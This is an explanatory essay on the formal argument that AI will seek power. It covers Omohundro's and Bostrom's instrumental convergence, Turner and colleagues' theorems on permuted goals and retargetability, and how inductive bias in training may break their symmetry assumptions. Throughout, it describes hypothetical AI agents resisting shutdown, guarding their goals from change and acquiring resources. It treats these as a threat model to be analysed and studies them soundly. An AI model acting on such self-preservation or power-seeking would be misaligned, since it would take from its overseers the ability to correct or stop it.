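# Inductive bias and outcome symmetry in arguments that AI will seek power

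## The power-seeking argument and the training of neural networks

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to fill a warehouse with paperclips will both get further if they keep running and have more money, energy and computing power. The argument that advanced artificial intelligence will seek power starts from this claim. If almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, then people should expect a machine to resist shutdown and gather resources, possibly at their expense, even if they do not know exactly what its goal is.

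The claim entered the study of AI through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's favourite example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so shutdown is a very bad result by its own standard, and it will act to prevent shutdown. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost all goals. Omohundro added that it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. This is a strong claim, because it makes how a system acquired its goal irrelevant to the argument.

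Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in most situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, resources, better reasoning, better technology and the protection of one's present goals from change. The argument applies even to an agent that doesn't care about its own survival, as long as it has a goal that concerns the future and might be able to advance that goal by continuing to exist. Even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources, if it gave up nothing to get them, because it could always check again that there are 32. Bostrom adds that an agent may find gathering more resources not worth the effort if it has no easy way to acquire them or if its rivals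 already hold everything within reach.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims within this thesis, that power would be useful to an agent's goals and that the agent would pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what else it values, so the argument depends on which goals real systems end up with.

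Researchers formalised the argument because the informal version divided its audience. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted against it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described the existing arguments as "purely philosophical", obvious to some readers and preposterous to others. One critic they cite held that intelligent behaviour naturally tends towards ethics. They answered with a mathematical model of an agent that acts across several regions of a universe, and showed that the agent will generally take resources even from a region whose condition it does not care about, provided it gets back at least as much as it uses to take them. Other sceptics suspected that talk of power-hungry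 machines merely projected human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to answer them with theorems that derive the tendency from the structure of the agent's environment, without assuming anything about instincts.

### A small decision problem

Those theorems use a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy assigns an action to every state.

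A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), with one corridor added, serves as an example. Pac-Man stands at a junction. If he goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he enters a corridor from which he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Death, cherry and apple are terminal states, meaning that once Pac-Man reaches one, he stays there and collects its reward at every step. Let the rewards be 5 for death, 6 for the cherry, and 0 everywhere else.

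Whether the agent should go left or right depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. Going left reaches the ghost after one step and has value 5γ/(1 − γ). Going right for the cherry takes two steps and has value 6γ²/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.5, these values are 5 and 3, so the optimal policy is to go left and die after one step. When γ is 0.9, they are 45 and 48.6, so the optimal policy is to go for the cherry. The switch happens at γ = 5/6. As γ approaches 1, the optimal choice depends increasingly on where the agent finishes rather than on the route.

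For a far-sighted agent, then, we can ignore the steps and assign values directly to outcomes, the end results that the agent can bring about. This game has three outcomes. In a larger game, an outcome might be a whole history of observations, or whatever is on the screen after a thousand steps. A utility function (the term comes from economics) gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

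A permutation relabels the outcomes by swapping them with one another. For example, swapping death and the cherry changes the utility function from (death 5, cherry 6, apple 0) to (death 6, cherry 5, apple 0). The maze and the three numbers stay the same, but the far-sighted agent now turns left. Three numbers can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways, and the theorems rely on counting how many of these versions favour staying alive.

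Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could achieve a wide range of them. Pac-Man can still reach two outcomes from the corridor, but he can reach nothing further from the ghost. Entering the corridor therefore counts as power-seeking, in a much milder sense than the everyday one.

### How a network comes to behave as it does

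In the example, someone writes down a utility function and then works out the best policy for it, but nobody makes a neural network that way. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they prove them only for optimal policies.

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the structure of the formula, meaning how many layers of calculation it has and how each layer feeds the next. Training starts from initial weights, which are usually small random numbers, and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight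 a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting, and its success is measured by reward. The common "policy gradient" methods update the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations.

More than one solution may fit the training data. For example, a model with three weights, a, b and c, could compute y = a + bx + cx² and be trained on just two points, (0, 1) and (1, 2). The first point requires a = 1, and the second then requires b + c = 1, but the data do not determine b and c individually. The line 1 + x and the curve 1 + x² both fit perfectly, as does any blend of the two. These solutions nearly agree between the training points, but at x = 3 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10.

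In a model this simple, gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the perfect fit closest to the initial weights. If all three weights start at zero, b and c each finish at one half, and the prediction at x = 3 is 7. If b starts at 1 and the others at zero, the result is the straight line and the prediction is 4. If c starts at 1 and the others at zero, the prediction is 10. The architecture also affects the result. Suppose the designer writes the last term as 10cx² instead of cx². The model can express exactly the same curves as before, but any change in c now changes the x² term ten times as much. Gradient descent from zero weights on the same two data points then ends very near 1 + x², and the prediction is about 9.9 instead of 7.

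Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The introductory website AISafety.info gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a couple of days, draws straight lines between the entries, and extends the outermost lines forever. The graph is quite good near the entries, but further out it predicts that energy will fall without limit, whereas real energy levels go up and down. Adding more entries would not fix this. Some bias is unavoidable, because a procedure with no preference among the fits would have no basis for any prediction away from the data. Large networks do not follow the "closest fit" rule of the three-weight model, and their biases have to be worked out through experiment and theory. Of the candidate biases, a preference for simple functions bears most directly on goals.

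### Reward, utility and the learned goal

Discussions of power-seeking often use "reward" for three different things. The training reward is a signal that determines how the weights change. The utility function of an idealised agent is part of a mathematical model, and the agent maximises it by definition. The learned goal is the objective that best describes what a trained system pursues, and researchers can identify it only by examining the system.

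Alexander Turner, who also led the work on optimal policies, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the training signal should be distinguished from the trained agent's goals. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the good behaviour, which were presumably about trash and cans. When the robot later learns that the button exists and what it does, it would have little reason to seize it, because past training has built up computations aimed at putting trash away, and pressing the button would only reinforce button-pressing. Turner concludes that reward will probably not be the main thing such an agent pursues.

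One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness. His other reply is closer to the curve-fitting example. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in training, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The training data fit all three aims equally well, just as two points fit both a line and a curve, so inductive bias determines which aim the agent will pursue when they call for different actions.

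Experimenters have observed this on a small scale. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy environment in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept competently collecting keys, though most were now useless. Its learned goal seems to have been at least partly about keys.

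Turner's prediction about reward is less secure than his distinction. He restricts the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building an explicit model of the world, and says he has not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He also allows that a broad mixture of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, since reward may be the one thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. This concession is significant because developers do train general-purpose systems on broad mixtures of tasks. One early reply to the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimisers of anything, but doubted the particular departures that Turner described. Still, if an agent did learn to pursue reward, one would have to discover this about the agent, because the definition of the training signal does not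 establish it.

The distinction between reward and learned goals does not rule out power-seeking. The same essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might well want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. A robot devoted to putting trash away has Omohundro's reason to guard its goal, whether or not it has any interest in reward. But the argument now has to be about learned goals, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they speak "somewhat loosely" when they let reward functions stand in for the goals of trained agents.

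The theorems treat outcomes as interchangeable. If one assignment of values to outcomes is a possible goal, its relabelled versions count equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some versions might be more likely in practice than others. Training gives a definite reason to expect this, because a network's initial weights, architecture and bias towards some functions over others may make certain goals much easier to learn than their relabelled counterparts. Losing the symmetry does not by itself defeat the argument for power-seeking, because the effect depends on which goals training favours. A bias towards goals that an agent can satisfy by staying where it is would make power-seeking rarer than the count suggests. A bias towards goals that concern the whole world over a long future would make it more common, and a bias unrelated to how many options a goal requires might leave the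 proportion about the same. Which of these describes the training of real networks is partly an empirical question, and partly depends on how much symmetry the theorems needed in the first place.

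## Neutrality: treating outcomes as interchangeable

A voting rule, which picks a winner from everyone's ballots, is neutral if it treats the candidates as interchangeable. This means that relabelling the candidates on every ballot relabels the winner in the same way. The power-seeking theorems require a similar but weaker property of the procedure that turns a utility function into a choice. The proofs don't rely on the comparison with voting, but an election makes it easy to see which procedures have the property.

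### Neutral and anonymous voting rules

A voting rule is neutral if, for every set of ballots and every relabelling of the candidates, relabelling the ballots relabels the winner in the same way. Suppose seven people rank Ada, Ben and Cleo, and the candidate with the most first places wins. Three voters choose the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. Two choose Ben, Cleo, Ada, and two choose Cleo, Ben, Ada. Ada wins with three first places to two each for Ben and Cleo. If the names Ada and Ben are swapped on every ballot, three ballots read Ben, Ada, Cleo, two read Ada, Cleo, Ben, and two read Cleo, Ada, Ben, so Ben wins with three first places. A relabelling can also change all three names at once. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, write neutrality as f(πR) = πf(R), where R is the set of ballots, π is the relabelling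 and f is the rule. They study rules that return a full ranking, but the formula is the same for rules that return one winner.

Suppose instead that Ada already holds the office and keeps it unless a challenger gets more than half of the first places. Ada wins on the original ballots. After the swap, Ben has only three first places out of seven, so Ada wins again, and the rule is not neutral. It is anonymous, however, meaning that the result stays the same if any two voters exchange ballots. A dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, is neutral but not anonymous. Swapping two candidates' names on every ballot also swaps them in the result, but exchanging the dictator's ballot with another voter's can change the winner.

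Both properties appear in a well-known argument for majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a vote between two alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he required the rule to accept every possible combination of votes, to be anonymous and neutral, and to have "positive responsiveness". This means that if some voters switch to an alternative and nobody switches away from it, the result cannot move against that alternative, and a tie becomes a win for it. May proved that only majority rule meets all these requirements. Neutrality excludes, for example, a rule that convicts a defendant only if two thirds of a jury agree and acquits otherwise. Positive responsiveness excludes inverse majority rule, under which the alternative with fewer votes wins, and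 a rule that always declares a tie.

### From an electorate to a single chooser

The definition applies to an agent if outcomes replace candidates and a single utility function replaces the ballots. Anonymity is then trivial, because there is no other voter to exchange ballots with. An agent that maximises its own utility is like a dictatorship with one voter, so it is neutral, as dictatorships are.

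Turner and colleagues also mention voting, but in their analogy the voters are relabelled versions of a distribution over reward functions, and they "vote" on which of two states offers more power. Neutrality instead concerns how a procedure responds when someone relabels its one ballot.

Alexander Turner illustrates the theorems with a robot that must choose a cherry, an apple or a banana. Let the utility function u give the cherry 10, the apple 5 and the banana 0, and let φ be the permutation that swaps the cherry with the banana. Applying φ to a set of outcomes A gives the set φA, so {cherry} becomes {banana}. Applying φ to u gives φu, under which the cherry is worth 0, the apple 5 and the banana 10. Write f(A | u) for the probability that the robot picks something in A when its utility function is u. The robot's procedure is neutral if

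f(A | u) = f(φA | φu)

for every set of outcomes, every utility function and every permutation. Turner and Tadepalli call this "invariant" under joint permutation, because φ acts on the outcomes and the utility function together.

The table shows how five procedures behave under this swap. The satisficer picks at random among the fruits worth at least 3. The stubborn chooser takes the cherry whatever its utility function.

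| Procedure | Chance of the cherry under u | Chance of the banana under φu | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Satisficer | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| Uniformly random chooser | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Stubborn chooser | 1 | 0 | no |

Checking a single swap can reveal a violation of neutrality, but proving neutrality requires a general argument. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities is neutral. The permutation moves each number together with its outcome, so the procedure's inputs are the same list of numbers as before. This also holds for gambles. A 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple has an expected utility of 8.5 under u, and so does a 70% chance of the banana and a 30% chance of the apple under φu. The proof covers agents that choose randomly but are more likely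 to choose better options, and agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best.

The permutation must also leave the menu unchanged. If the robot has no access to mangoes, swapping the cherry with a mango replaces a fruit it can pick with one it can't. Even a maximiser would then fail the equation, though it has no bias against mangoes. The theorems for these procedures therefore use only permutations that map the set of available options onto itself.

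The minimiser in the table resembles inverse majority rule, and the uniformly random chooser resembles the rule that always declares a tie. Neutrality allows both rules, so May needed positive responsiveness to exclude them. The power-seeking theorems have no equivalent requirement, so they also apply to agents that minimise their utility or ignore it. Turner and Tadepalli could therefore drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally, which the earlier work on optimal policies had made.

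### Why a one-sided condition is enough

Suppose the cherry is within the robot's reach, while the apple and the banana are in a storeroom. Entering the storeroom is then the power-seeking move, as entering the corridor was for Pac-Man. The theorems conclude that most versions of a utility function lead the robot into the storeroom. If the robot also had a bias towards the storeroom, this would only strengthen the conclusion, so full neutrality is more than the argument needs. With A as the smaller set, {cherry}, Turner and Tadepalli replace the equation with an inequality:

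f(A | u) ≤ f(φA | φu)

This must hold for every utility function u and for each φ that swaps the cherry with one of the storeroom fruits. If the cherry and the apple swap values, the apple must then have at least as good a chance as the cherry had before the swap. The same applies to the banana.

The direction of a bias matters. An unbiased maximiser takes the cherry in two of the six versions of u. If the robot adds 6 points to each storeroom fruit before comparing, a cherry worth 10 loses to a fruit worth 5, which now counts as 11. The robot therefore enters the storeroom in all six versions. It is no longer neutral, but the inequality still holds.

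If the robot adds the 6 points to the cherry instead, a cherry worth 5 counts as 11 and beats a fruit worth 10. The robot then takes the cherry in four cases out of six, so the tendency reverses. The inequality also fails. When the cherry is worth 5 and the apple 10, the robot is certain to take the cherry. When the two exchange values, the inequality requires the robot to be certain to take the apple, but the robot still takes the cherry.

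A smaller bias towards the cherry may not change how often the robot enters the storeroom. With a bonus of 3 points, the robot would still choose a cherry worth 8 over an apple worth 10, so the inequality fails for some utility functions. But for the values 10, 5 and 0, a cherry worth 5 counts as only 8, and the robot enters the storeroom in four cases out of six, as it did without the bonus. The inequality is therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. A bias towards the smaller set removes the theorems' guarantee, but whether it also removes the tendency depends on its size relative to the differences in utility.

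The inequality by itself guarantees that at least as many versions favour the storeroom as favour the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli's general result needs a further condition to show that the majority grows in proportion to the number of outcomes in the larger set. Roughly, swapping the cherry with the apple must not reduce the chance of the banana, and swapping the cherry with the banana must not reduce the chance of the apple. They construct an example without this condition in which the six versions split three to three, but it is artificial because it uses scores that do not behave like probabilities.

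### A fairness axiom and an empirical property

The people who design an election can choose a neutral rule, and they usually have a moral reason to do so. Xia (2022) writes in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that social choice theorists widely regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands" of fairness. Athanasoglou and colleagues give the example of a department hiring a new colleague, where neutrality means that the candidates' identities should not bias the result. This moral reason doesn't apply when the outcomes are objects such as cherries, which are not owed fairness. Whether a training procedure is neutral is a factual question that has to be investigated.

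Experimenters could do this by training many robots with the highest reward for the cherry, then swapping the cherry and apple rewards and training many more. If 90 out of 100 robots in the first batch took the cherry but only 60 out of 100 in the second took the apple, the training would be biased towards cherries and the inequality would fail. Here u is the training reward and f covers the whole process of training and then acting, so the experimenters would not need to know the robots' learned goals.

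The behaviour of very simple learners can be worked out mathematically, without an experiment. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a learner that tries out the five possible opening moves of a video game, records the reward for each, and settles on the move with the highest estimate. After enough trials it has almost certainly tried every move, so it behaves like a maximiser, and swapping the rewards redirects it. This learner treats the moves as entries in a table, all equally easy to learn about. A neural network typically receives outcomes as images or text, and some may be easier for it to recognise or reach. Swapping the rewards for the cherry and the apple doesn't remove such differences, since the cherry is still red and close by and the apple is still in the storeroom.

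Departing from neutrality can also be desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence as a possible justification for a jury rule that favours acquittal. A developer who worries about power-seeking might similarly welcome a training procedure that breaks the inequality through a bias against outcomes that require power.

May's requirement that a rule accept every combination of votes corresponds to the closure premise in the power-seeking theorems, which holds that every permuted version of a plausible objective is also plausible. Closure is a separate assumption from neutrality, because a training procedure could respond neutrally to any reward function even if its developers only gave it a narrow range of them.

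### When the input does not determine a winner

A voting rule that is both anonymous and neutral cannot always name exactly one winner. Suppose three voters submit the rankings Ada, Ben, Cleo; Ben, Cleo, Ada; and Cleo, Ada, Ben. If Ada is renamed Ben, Ben is renamed Cleo, and Cleo is renamed Ada, the first ballot becomes the second, the second becomes the third, and the third becomes the first. The pile of ballots is unchanged, so an anonymous rule must return the same winner, but a neutral rule must return the renamed winner, who is a different candidate.

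This conflict arises only in elections of certain sizes. Xia cites an exact condition due to the economist Hervé Moulin: the conflict exists if and only if the number of candidates is a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of voters. Three candidates and three voters meet this condition, because 3 divides 3. With seven voters the only such divisor is 7, so some anonymous and neutral rule can always pick one of three candidates. Counting first places is not such a rule, because two candidates could tie with three each. The condition is stricter for rules that return a full ranking. Athanasoglou and colleagues show that every prime factor of the number of voters must then be greater than the number of candidates, which rules out every even number of voters.

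Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version of this problem that covers chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as voting. If some relabelling turns one contestant into another and leaves all the data unchanged, no rule that ignores the contestants' identities can produce a strict ranking from the data alone. A rule can leave the tie in place, favour someone by identity, use chance, or bring in outside data. Xia describes two common ways to break ties in elections. Using a ranking of the candidates fixed in advance violates neutrality, and letting one designated voter decide violates anonymity. In committee elections, according to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), the rules that fail neutrality are usually the ones that need some form of tie-breaking.

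With only one ballot, the problem arises when a utility function gives two outcomes the same value. If the cherry and the apple are both worth 10, swapping them leaves the utility function unchanged, so a neutral robot must be equally likely to take either. Always taking the cherry would violate neutrality, but flipping a coin would not. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise assumes that agents break ties at random, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either of two options that are permutations of each other.

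A learner faces something like a tie when its training data fit several goals equally well. If the target is always the only red object, for example, the data fit both reaching the target and reaching the red object. Developers can break the tie by adding examples in which the target is blue. Otherwise, the learned goal depends on chance, through the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, which works like a ranking fixed in advance. The parallel with Feys's theorem is loose, because two goals can fit the data equally well even if no relabelling swaps them and leaves the data unchanged. Redness may be easier to detect than the target's other distinguishing features, so training may favour it for a reason that researchers could discover but that has nothing to do with what the developers wanted.

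Swapping b and c in the three-weight model y = a + bx + cx² changes neither its fit to the two training points nor a start with all weights at zero. Because of this symmetry, gradient descent from zero keeps b and c equal, which is why it ended at an even blend of the line and the curve. If b and c start at random values from the same distribution, the result leans towards the line as often as towards the curve, so training is neutral between them on average. Writing the last term as 10cx² breaks the symmetry. With small random initial weights, different runs still give slightly different predictions, but almost all of them end near the curve. Random initial weights therefore keep training neutral only if the rest of the procedure also treats the two outcomes symmetrically.

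## Counting permuted goals: how the theorems work

The power-seeking theorems use a counting argument. Swapping the values a goal assigns to two outcomes turns a goal that favours death into one that favours survival. If the swap never turns two different goals into the same one, at least as many goals favour survival as death. Turner and colleagues developed this argument, and Turner and Tadepalli showed how the majority grows with the number of options.

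### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, starting from the optimal value V*_R(s, γ). This is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s when its reward function is R and its discount factor is γ. A state with a high optimal value is a good place from which to pursue R. To measure how good a state is for goals in general, they average its optimal value over a probability distribution D of reward functions.

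This average needs two corrections. The agent receives R(s) just for starting in s, which it has no control over, so they subtract R(s). The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale it:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R from D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose D draws the reward of every state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Pac-Man stays dead once the ghost has caught him, so the power of the dead state is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the corridor he can go to whichever fruit has the higher reward, so the power of the corridor is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. If he could choose among a hundred fruits there, the corridor's power would be 100/101. One action seeks more power than another if it leads to a state with more power.

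A far-sighted agent loses little power from a move it can easily reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can each reach the other in one step, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, where the discount factor γ is close to 1 for a far-sighted agent. Large losses of power therefore come from moves that the agent can't easily undo, such as dying.

But the result depends on D. If D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for death and 0 for everything else, death has a power of 1 and the corridor has a power of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a conclusion that did not depend on choosing a convenient distribution, so they compared each D with all its permuted versions.

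They also show that the definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one example, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to a state with power 2/3, with rewards again independent and uniform. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does and more, but moving there is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

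### Copies of an option set

To compare what an agent can do in different parts of its environment, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the discounted time the agent would spend in each state. For any reward function, the policy's value is the sum of these times, each multiplied by its state's reward. The agent's options are all the lists of times it can bring about.

One option set contains a copy of another if some permutation of the states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Applying the permutation twice must return every state to its original place, as a swap does. Swapping death with the cherry turns "stay dead forever" into "stay at the cherry forever", which Pac-Man can do if he survives. The survival options therefore contain a copy of the death option. The reverse is false, because no permutation can turn two different fruit options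 into the same death option.

If a reward function makes death strictly better than survival in the long run, swapping the rewards of death and the cherry makes survival strictly better. Swapping them again restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions can't have the same swapped version. So for every reward function, at least as many of its permuted versions favour survival as favour death. Turner and colleagues similarly prove that the state with more options has at least as much power for at least half the permuted versions of any distribution D with bounded rewards.

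One of their theorems holds for every discount factor, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The Pac-Man maze doesn't meet this requirement, because dying takes one step and reaching a fruit takes two. The delay can reverse the result. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 5, 6 and 0 for the three outcomes, and no reward in the corridor, four of the six ways of assigning the rewards make death optimal. Another of their theorems covers agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. It compares only where the agent can end up, so it applies to the maze.

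This second theorem has a corollary about shutdown. An agent that maximises average reward tends not to stay forever in any particular state if it could stay in others instead. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't move on after shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

Some distributions don't require counting versions. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so survival must be at least as likely as death to be optimal under D itself. In the three-outcome maze, survival is twice as likely as death to be optimal.

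### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and Tadepalli count the versions of a goal more exactly. The orbit of a utility function is the set of all versions made by permuting its values among the outcomes. If Pac-Man cares only about where he ends up, and death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the orbit has six members.

| Version | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | How a swap produces it |
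|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 5 | 0 | death | starting version |
| b | 10 | 0 | 5 | death | starting version |
| c | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | from a, swapping death and cherry |
| d | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | from b, swapping death and cherry |
| e | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | from a, swapping death and apple |
| f | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | from b, swapping death and apple |

Two versions favour death and four favour survival. Any other three distinct numbers would give the same split. If two values are equal, the orbit is smaller. Values of 10, 0 and 0 give only three versions, one favouring death and two favouring survival.

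For the general statement, let A be the smaller set of outcomes, {death}, and B the larger set, {cherry, apple}. Write p(B | u) for the probability that the agent brings about something in B when its utility function is u. The agent chooses B over A "for most" versions, by a factor of n, if every orbit satisfies

(number of versions with p(B | u) > p(A | u)) ≥ n × (number of versions with p(B | u) < p(A | u))

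In the table, 4 ≥ 2 × 2, so the factor is 2. The condition covers every orbit separately, so it applies whatever the three values are.

The definition ignores ties, which can matter a lot. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in versions d and e, where death is worth 0. In the other four versions, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so survival and death are equally likely. Only two of the six versions strictly favour survival, but the inequality still holds because none favours death. In general, then, at least n/(n + 1) of the versions are guaranteed to either favour B or produce a tie.

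The definition also records only which set is more likely, not by how much. Turner and Tadepalli include an agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where the "temperature" T controls how random its choices are. At T = 1, it dies with probability 0.993 when death is worth 10 and 0.007 when death is worth 5, so survival is more likely in four versions and death in two, as before. Above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely in all six versions, because the choice is random enough that having two fruits to choose from matters more than how the utilities are assigned.

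### Retargetability and the counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem applies to any procedure that is n-fold retargetable from A to B. This means that for each orbit there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Applied to any version that favours A, each of the n permutations produces a version that favours B.
2. The versions produced in this way are all among the goals under consideration.
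3. Two different permutations never produce the same version, even if they start from different versions that favour A.

The conclusion is that the agent chooses B over A for most versions by a factor of n.

For the maximising Pac-Man, n is 2. One permutation swaps death with the cherry, and the other swaps death with the apple. The cherry swap turns a and b into c and d, and the apple swap turns them into e and f. All four results favour survival, so the first condition holds. The second condition holds if the goals under consideration include every assignment of numbers to the three outcomes, because all four results are then included. The third condition holds because c and d are different from e and f.

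The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose k versions in an orbit favour A. Each permutation is reversible, so it turns these k versions into k distinct versions. By the first two conditions, the new versions all favour B and count as possible goals. The n permutations together give n groups of k versions, and by the third condition the groups don't overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least n × k versions that favour B.

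The third condition prevents double counting. A contrived procedure could make Pac-Man die in versions b, c and e and survive in a, d and f. Swapping death with either fruit turns each version in which he dies into one in which he survives, so the first condition holds for both swaps. But applied to the three death versions, the two swaps produce only three different survival versions, each of them twice. The orbit therefore splits evenly, even though each death version has two survival counterparts.

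Neutral procedures avoid this problem. Suppose Pac-Man is more likely to die than to survive under some version, so death has a probability above 1/2. If death and the cherry exchange values, neutrality gives the cherry death's previous probability, which makes survival more likely than death, as the first condition requires. If death and the apple exchange values instead, the apple gets a probability above 1/2. The cherry and the apple can't both be above 1/2 in one version, so the two swaps never produce the same version. The argument also works with only the one-sided inequality.

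Retargetability doesn't require the parameter to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that dies only if the dial is set to 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers makes it survive, so the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by a factor of 5, although the agent has the same three outcomes. This factor depends on how the agent's settings correspond to its choices, and the number of outcomes in each set is only one thing that can determine it.

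For agents that choose by expected utility, the factor comes from the number of copies. B contains n copies of A if n different permutations each turn A into part of B, and each permutation leaves the other copies where they are. If the options available after survival contain 500 copies of those available after death, the theorem guarantees that at least 500/501 of the versions favour survival or produce a tie. Turner and colleagues conjectured this result, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved it.

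The guarantee can be slightly too low because only whole copies count. If death led to 2 final states and survival to 51, only 25 separate copies of the pair would fit among the 51, so the guarantee would be 25/26, or about 96.2%. For a maximiser with no ties, direct counting gives 51/53, about 0.1 percentage points higher.

### When more options are not enough

Having more options in B than in A does not by itself produce the tendency. Turner's counterexample has one option in A, whose outcome is certain, and two options in B, both gambles. In the maze, suppose going left still means certain death, but Pac-Man can no longer choose a fruit directly. If he goes right, he must choose between two tunnels. The first leads to the cherry with probability 0.3 and to the apple with probability 0.7, and the second has these probabilities reversed.

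Let the three values be 10, 8 and 0. When death is worth 10, it is better than either tunnel. When death is worth 8, one fruit is worth 10 and the other 0, so the better tunnel has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and death is still better. Pac-Man should go right only when death is worth 0. Death is now the best choice in four of the six versions, although survival offers two options and death only one.

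The counting proof fails here because B contains no copy of A. Swapping death with the cherry turns certain death into a certain cherry, but neither tunnel leads to the cherry with certainty. So swapping death with the same fruit every time, whichever fruit that is, doesn't turn every goal that favours death into one that favours survival. For example, if death is worth 8 and the cherry 10, Pac-Man goes left both before and after their values are swapped. Swapping death with whichever fruit is worth 0 sends him right, but it turns the four versions that favour death into only two that favour survival.

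With the values 10, 5 and 0, survival would still have the higher value in four of the six versions, because the better tunnel is worth 7 when death is worth 5. The tendency may therefore exist without copies, but it then depends on the particular utilities and probabilities. The copy relation allows the theorem to cover every orbit at once.

This also limits what one can conclude about a complicated environment by counting an agent's options. The options that come with power have to include counterparts of the options available without it, with the same pattern of probabilities. Turner and colleagues expect many environments with a regular layout to meet this requirement. For instance, if a robot can reach three similar rooms, swapping the room numbers turns what it can do in one room into what it can do in another. They note that irregular randomness can make the requirement hard to satisfy,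 and leave sets of options that are "almost similar" to future work.

### The premises of a forecast

Three symmetry premises are needed to get from this mathematics to a forecast that a trained agent will probably seek power:

- **Neutrality.** Relabelling the outcomes in a goal relabels the agent's choice in the same way. A bias towards the larger set of outcomes is also acceptable.
- **Closure.** If a goal is plausible, so are its permuted versions.
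- **Even weighting.** All members of an orbit are about equally likely to be the goal that the agent ends up with.

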